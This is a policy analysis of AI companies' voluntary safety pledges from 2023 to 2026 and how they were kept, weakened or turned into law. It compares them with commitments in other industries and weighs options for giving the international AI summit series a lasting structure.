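The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more specific than most summit texts. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them in full. Each company promised to assess its most capable models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it planned to stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or release the model. The companies agreed to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

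Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The number was the same in METR's March edition and in the newest count, in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026).

The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that took it seriously to publish. More than half of the twelve frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so at least seven companies apparently published theirs in the three months around the Paris summit. Governments at the nuclear security summits hurried in much the same way. The companies had no further deadline after Paris, and no other signatory has published a framework since.

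METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese signatories are among the six, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, but so is Mistral, Europe's best-known developer. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that its customers can download its models and build in the controls they need, which might have been a good reason not to sign the pledge but doesn't excuse breaking it.

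The summit prompted at most nine frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and the pledge drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

A company can also publish a framework without keeping the whole promise. METR found that only eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a model's development. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not met every part of the pledge, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and much of the wording was too vague to tell whether a company had kept its word.

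### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 and now publishes one list of measures it will take whatever its competitors do, and another of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

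Anthropic (2026) also cited the limits of its tests, which often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon, and by the time a slower laboratory study had finished, more powerful models were available. The company added that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without government help. It maintains that the earlier policy worked in other ways, by pushing it to build better filters against weapons questions and by encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months.

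Those reasons are plausible, though they come from the company that made the change. They also show the problem with a promise to stop, because if only one company pauses, it loses money and the dangerous model may arrive anyway. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pause pledges. The companies' old and new texts are public, so it matters little here that, as Axios cautions, several of the institute's reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter rules.

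Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks line by line. Three-quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For instance, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020–2024. The next version dropped the figure and replaced the dates with "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had sharpened its definitions.

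The three-quarters figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, slightly under half of all the changes weakened a commitment, though a new promise doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one.

Readers would have missed many of these changes. Companies made 392 significant changes in the eight revisions that came with a summary, but they left 118 out of the summaries and mentioned another 134 only in general terms. They were also less likely to clearly identify changes that weakened their policies than changes that strengthened them. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The signatories had promised in Seoul to be open about such changes, so failing to disclose them is arguably itself a breach of the pledge. Zhu relied on Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact figures are less certain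 than the overall pattern.

### The White House pledges of 2023

Companies had made an earlier set of eight promises to President Biden's White House, including to test models for dangers, share information about risks and label AI-generated content. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company scored 1 on a question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it was doing what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

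Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average was 17 per cent, and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

The score is better evidence that outsiders could not check the promise than that eleven companies broke it by leaving their models unguarded. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and a careful company might keep its security arrangements secret. The pledge required public reporting only on models' abilities, limits and risks. Some signatories also had little to protect, because they mostly used other companies' models or, like Meta at the time, gave their main models away.

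The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, had the highest scores. They may have taken the pledge more seriously, or they may already have been doing more of this work. As with the G7's promises, a high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything.

### From pledges to law

Even a weak pledge can give lawmakers a text to start from. Anthropic argues that the companies' frameworks helped shape the European Union's code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, agrees.

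The EU's code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding and carries fines. The code requires companies to have a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and notify the EU's AI Office within five business days of any update. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but both must still obey the AI Act.

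California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that ignores its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours for most incidents. These rules go further than OpenAI had on its own. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

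California's law has a loophole that lets a company avoid breaking its framework by rewriting it. The company must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, but it does not have to list every commitment it has weakened. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but they give no sign that it has helped. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each change and state whether it weakens or strengthens the commitment.

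The companies may have contributed useful expertise or captured the rule-making. They had tried out the frameworks before governments made them compulsory, so lawmakers knew the idea was workable, but the law also required little that the leading companies weren't already doing. Drafting rules more openly can reduce the risk of capture. Officials and executives negotiated the 2023 White House pledges without public debate, whereas the EU's code went through several drafts with comments from companies, campaigners and independent experts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

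Companies have also resisted stricter laws. In 2024, OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill that would have required outside audits. Its co-founder Greg Brockman helped start a campaign group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes mandatory testing before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic supported a safety bill in Illinois in 2026, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs regulation.

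In June 2026 the American government stopped the release of an AI model without relying on a pledge or a new law. Days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend the model under export controls. These controls normally restrict what leaves a country, but they can also cover a model that is public online because people abroad can use it. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

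This was much stronger than anything officials could do under a testing agreement. But a case-by-case order gives companies little idea of what will be allowed next time, and predictability is one of the main things they want from government. Such an order also depends on one government's judgement of its own interests, and other countries have no say in it.

### Two new promises in 2026

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

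1. Monitoring of models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the administration announced dates for carrying it out, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" for the board committee to meet by the January date.

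Outsiders should be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, so this promise is easier to check than most, but the audit's quality will be harder to judge. Companies will choose their own auditors because the government will not appoint them, and the accord doesn't prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Listed companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow common accounting standards and face a regulator if they overlook fraud. AI auditors have no established equivalent of those standards or that regulator.

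The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). So did four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It is separate from France's 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace.

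ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers agreed to publish the known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models and have a way to shut them down. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm. Together they would create a common evaluation method, based partly on the work of the network of AI institutes, and publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection. If that happens, outsiders could compare companies far more easily than Wang and colleagues could.

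The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The signatories do not include the United States, China, Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting and have two of the leading testing institutes, but neither signed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord.

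| Pledge | Companies | Most checkable promise | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 | Report models' abilities and limits | None | Nobody |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Nobody officially |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | An auditor the company chooses |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 | Publish evaluation results in a common format | None | Independent experts, not yet named |

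A company can sign a new pledge without accounting for its last one. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that agreed to another set of pledges in December, the ten "Dumfries House Principles", after talks that began with an invitation from King Charles III.

### What happened in other industries

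The Christchurch Call is the best case for trusting promises between officials and companies. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day. Two months later Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and President Macron persuaded governments and technology companies to join the Call and promise action against such material. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, in 2017. After the Call, the companies turned it into an independent organisation with its own staff. Its members share digital fingerprints of terrorist videos, so that each can recognise copies of videos that another has found.

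The system had visible results. When a gunman broadcast an attack in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut him off within two minutes, but a copy on a smaller site drew more than three million views. Cooperation was in the companies' interest, since they had no wish to host these videos and would have lost advertising by doing so. Governments also began to require removal by law. Within weeks of the 2019 Christchurch attack, Australia made it a crime to leave such videos online, and in 2021 the EU gave platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order.

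Reactor builders had a harder promise to keep. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think-tank, brought the main exporters together in 2008, and in 2011 they published a code of conduct, which later lapsed. They promised, for example, to consider before selling a reactor whether the buyer's country could run it safely. A company that turned down a badly prepared customer could lose the sale to a competitor, and nobody could penalise one that sold anyway.

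DuPont's record on ozone closely resembles the AI companies' pause pledges. The company made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in 1975 it promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they harmed people's health. But DuPont itself would judge the evidence. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when American regulation looked less likely, and revived it in 1986, when regulation became a threat again. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence still didn't justify stopping. Eleven days later a panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning worldwide, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

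DuPont kept its promise thirteen years after making it, and only after outside scientists had settled the question of evidence. The Montreal Protocol, which governments had signed six months earlier, also meant that DuPont's competitors would have to cut production and that customers would need substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell. AI companies that promise to stop at a threshold mostly decide for themselves whether a model has reached it, and they have no assurance that their competitors will stop too.

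The chemical industry went furthest, by helping governments write binding rules for itself. During the 1980s Iraq used poison gas made partly with materials from Western suppliers, which embarrassed the industry. Companies advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and opened plants for trial inspections, so officials could work out how to look for weapons without exposing trade secrets. Under the resulting rules, a plant can cover sensitive equipment if it convinces inspectors in some other way that it is not hiding a violation. Governments signed the treaty in 1993, and its inspectors eventually visited about 240 industrial sites a year.

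Companies' cooperation made those inspections practical, but the treaty requires members to admit inspectors whether or not a company is willing. Companies also stood to lose business if their country didn't join, because members have to restrict trade in certain chemicals with nonmembers. In 1997 American manufacturers warned the Senate that rejecting the treaty could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved it five days before it took effect.

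## What would help the AI summits last?

A small permanent team would probably help the AI summits more than another declaration, since every host so far has brought its own staff and chosen its own subject. Velasco and colleagues recommended such a team in January 2025, in a detailed plan for the series. Others would move the work to smaller expert meetings or to the United Nations, and there is also a case for keeping the series loosely organized.

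To compare these ideas, suppose the United States refuses to sign the Geneva declaration in June 2027 and the United Arab Emirates then devotes the 2028 summit to investment. Something similar happened in Paris and New Delhi, but the scientific report and the network of testing institutes continued because their staff and money did not depend on the next host.

### A team, a core group and three hosts

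The plan's thirty authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, Chinese researchers and Google DeepMind staff. Not all of them agree with every recommendation. They compared the options for each of five decisions.

| Choice | Options | Preferred option | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts | Fixed rotation, competing bids, turns by region, or joint hosts | Regions take turns, and core members in each region bid two years ahead | Volunteers, with hosts known up to 2028 |
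| Staff | The host's own team, a small continuing team, or an independent secretariat | A small continuing team | The host's own team |
| Who attends | The host's guests, a fixed membership, a core group plus guests, or every country | A core group on frontier AI and a wider track on how AI can serve the public | The host's guests |
| Who sets the agenda | The host, parallel working groups, three successive hosts, or a steering committee | Three successive hosts, with the core group in charge of frontier AI | Mainly the host |
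| How often to meet | Yearly with online work in between, about every six months, or yearly with a technical meeting in between | Yearly with a technical meeting in between | 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva |

The continuing team would keep records, follow up on commitments and help each new host, which would add its own staff. Velasco and colleagues preferred such a team to an independent secretariat, which governments would have to negotiate and fund. An existing organisation would probably house a secretariat, and some governments might not trust that organisation. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD. A small team could grow later if governments gave it more to do.

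The core group would have about sixteen members, including the United States, China, India, Britain and the European Union. Members would qualify through their AI capabilities, experts, rules on AI or authority over leading developers. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps only as observers. Other countries would join the wider track.

The suggested list of core members includes no country in Africa or Latin America, so those regions could never host a summit if only core members can host, as the plan proposes. The list also leaves out Switzerland, although Velasco and colleagues wanted neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to attend.

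The past, present and next hosts would plan together, using a multi-year roadmap. The core group would set the agenda on frontier AI, while the host controlled the wider track. Between summits, the core group would hold a technical meeting to discuss the latest science and check progress on earlier promises. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series* also suggests working groups that continue from one summit to the next, and closer ties with the testing institutes. The joint plan warns that China, which is not in the institutes' network, might lose interest in a series that relied heavily on that network.

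Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to choose the next three hosts within six months and to adopt most of the other changes within a year. When Velasco and colleagues reviewed progress in July 2026, governments had announced hosts up to 2028 and more countries were taking part, but the rest of the plan was not yet in place. They also worried that the summits' growing popularity would crowd out work on frontier AI.

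Hosts have begun to cooperate more closely. Switzerland prepared its offer with India's help, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit before hosting its own, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition*. This is close to the three-host arrangement, though it creates no permanent role.

If the United States refused to sign in Geneva, a continuing team would still have the files, and the next technical meeting would still be scheduled. The Emirati hosts could fill the wider track with investment deals without removing frontier AI from the core group's agenda. But the plan gives each host the final say over what its summit produces, so the Emiratis could decline to publish anything the core group agreed on.

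The plan also leaves open whether one core member could block the others. If the group needed consensus, the United States could stop its work from the inside, as Russia has done at the OSCE. Governments could avoid this by letting willing members go ahead without the rest, as they did with the nuclear summits' gift baskets.

Velasco and colleagues accept that the team would need regular funding but do not say who should provide it. The sum need not be large. The Internet Governance Forum spent $1.17 million on staff in 2025, or about $73,000 each if split among sixteen core members. The team would be well placed to notice broken promises, but it might hesitate to embarrass the governments that fund it.

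Campaigners have reason to dislike the division into two tracks, which would bring AI companies into the core group and leave most campaigners in the wider track. CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* argues that civil society and academics have had little say in the summits' agendas.

The plan would probably also leave their main concerns to each summit's host, who could decide whether to discuss them. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop at which participants from five regions wanted more attention to present harms, such as biometric surveillance and the use of communities' data without consent. Leaving these harms to the host's discretion is a real drawback, but the broad agendas in Paris and New Delhi did not lead to firm commitments on them either.

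### Splitting the work up

Chatham House argued in February 2026 that experts, or governments from one region, should develop and test ideas in small meetings before large gatherings adopt them. Its examples include work on technical standards for AI safety and an effort by scientists and campaigners to agree on "red lines" for risks such as bioterrorism. Countries that are good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could then promote the results.

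An American refusal in Geneva or a change of subject in 2028 would have little effect on these meetings. Universities, foundations and interested governments would presumably pay for them, so no single withdrawal could end all the work, but each group would have to find its own money. Such meetings can last for decades, as the Pugwash conferences have.

However, governments would have made no promises, so there would be none to hold them to. Soviet scientists discussed arms control with Americans for decades before Gorbachev was willing to accept serious inspections. Chatham House itself says that many international efforts cannot succeed without the United States and China. Small meetings can let experts work out the details before governments are willing to commit, but those governments would still have to agree.

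Splitting up the work would also add to an already crowded calendar. Velasco points out that senior officials and executives can't attend every AI event and will skip those without a clear purpose. Latin American participants at the May workshop called the growing number of overlapping processes a governance problem in itself. Small foreign ministries would probably find it hardest to keep up.

### Moving it to the UN

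When António Guterres launched the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, he called it an "inclusive, stable home" for coordination where every country would have a seat (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). Inclusion matters because some of the countries left out of the nuclear security summits may later have resisted the summits' conclusions. The Dialogue's results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027 and 2028, according to the IPU, an association of national parliaments. The review gives governments an occasion to act on those results.

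Guterres went further on 23 November 2026 at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN co-hosted in Barbados. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, in The Brussels Times, reports that he asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. They could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework within a year*.

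Some of what Guterres described is fairly modest. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) mentions comparable assessments, common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents and help for countries that want to test AI in local conditions. He did not want one model for every country. The testing institutes have already begun work on comparable assessments. Independent oversight would be far harder, because governments would have to agree on who could examine American and Chinese companies.

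By the close of the summit, the call was now only to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Even with willing governments, a year would be tight, since negotiators needed longer than that for the 1992 climate treaty. A non-binding framework might be quicker. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, five weeks after making the call. He has promised to press the matter with his successor, who may have other priorities.

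The Dialogue would survive both an American refusal in Geneva and a change of subject in 2028, since its mandate comes from the General Assembly. The Assembly can also adopt texts by majority vote, as it did on military AI, so a single great power can't block them, though it can still ignore them. Governments do not have to report to the Dialogue, so until new oversight exists, no official body would be responsible for noticing broken promises. The UN and its donors would have to pay for that oversight while the UN is cutting jobs.

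President Macron made the toughest suggestion in Bridgetown when he said in a video message that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of November's Paris Call. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

If enough governments adopted Macron's idea, an American refusal to sign would matter less, because American companies would still want foreign customers. The Montreal Protocol similarly used trade to make countries join, and the EU's AI Act already binds foreign companies that sell there. But the United States might retaliate, and its opposition has helped defeat a European blacklist on money laundering.

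### Leaving the series loose

Velasco and colleagues also set out the case against too much structure. Governments may stay away if they feel bound by formal rules, and a host that can't shape a summit around its own priorities has less reason to spend money and political effort on it. They concluded that the summit series needs sustained political will more than any particular design.

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the summit, for example, told a conference in Bern in September 2026 that its most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, Netzwoche reports. That goal has little to do with international governance, but it helps explain why a small country is willing to pay for the summit.

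The claim that formality drives away great powers is only partly convincing. The United States signed the vague text in New Delhi, but it refused to sign texts in Paris and A Coruña that were no more binding. An informal format therefore won't keep a great power involved if that country dislikes what the others want to say.

Another worry is that formal rules would become outdated as AI changes. This is a good reason to keep a definition of frontier AI out of a treaty that takes years to amend, but a small staff and regular technical meetings would make it easier to keep up. The nuclear suppliers' list, for example, fell out of date while their informal group held no full meetings.

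If the summit series stays informal, the Emirati hosts could drop frontier AI from the agenda in 2028 without anyone's approval. They would pay for their own summit, and an American refusal to sign in 2027 would do little damage because so little depends on any country's signature. Outsiders would have to spot broken promises. Partnership on AI plans to track the promises, but some of its members are AI companies, so someone would also need to check its reports on company promises.

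### What Switzerland wants from Geneva

In July 2026 Rösti said that Switzerland aimed to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue on AI governance, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. At the May workshop, Switzerland's communications office said it was considering how to institutionalise the summit series without duplicating the UN Dialogue. It also said that Japan and the United Arab Emirates had shown interest in hosting a later summit.

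In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who handles AI at the Swiss communications office, listed the Internet Governance Forum, the OECD and several UN meetings, and promised to try to bring them together. The Geneva summit will take place back-to-back with AI for Good, a yearly UN technology conference in the same city. These plans may reduce duplication, but the Swiss have not said who would do the work after June 2027.

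GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) draws on a roundtable with Swiss officials and 52 written submissions. It recommends that the Geneva summit produce a few practical tools, such as templates for auditing AI systems, with a credible way to follow up on them, and it advises against starting a universal treaty process. The contributors were volunteers and invited guests, so they may not represent wider opinion.

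The May workshop dealt with broken promises more directly. Global Network Initiative reports that participants wanted a public register showing who had made each commitment and when it was due, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. The North American group also discussed yearly reviews of named members, but thought a simple tracker might be easier to achieve.

A register of summit promises would have helped after Seoul, where ministers agreed to work on risk thresholds. None appeared in Paris, and nobody had to explain why. The United States would not need to sign the register, and it could continue when the summits changed subject if someone other than the host maintained it. If Swiss officials ran it, they would probably stop updating it once their summit team disbanded. Passing it to each new host would put governments in charge of recording promises they might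 prefer to forget. The scientific report's secretariat already has permanent staff and could take it on, but judging governments might make the report less neutral.
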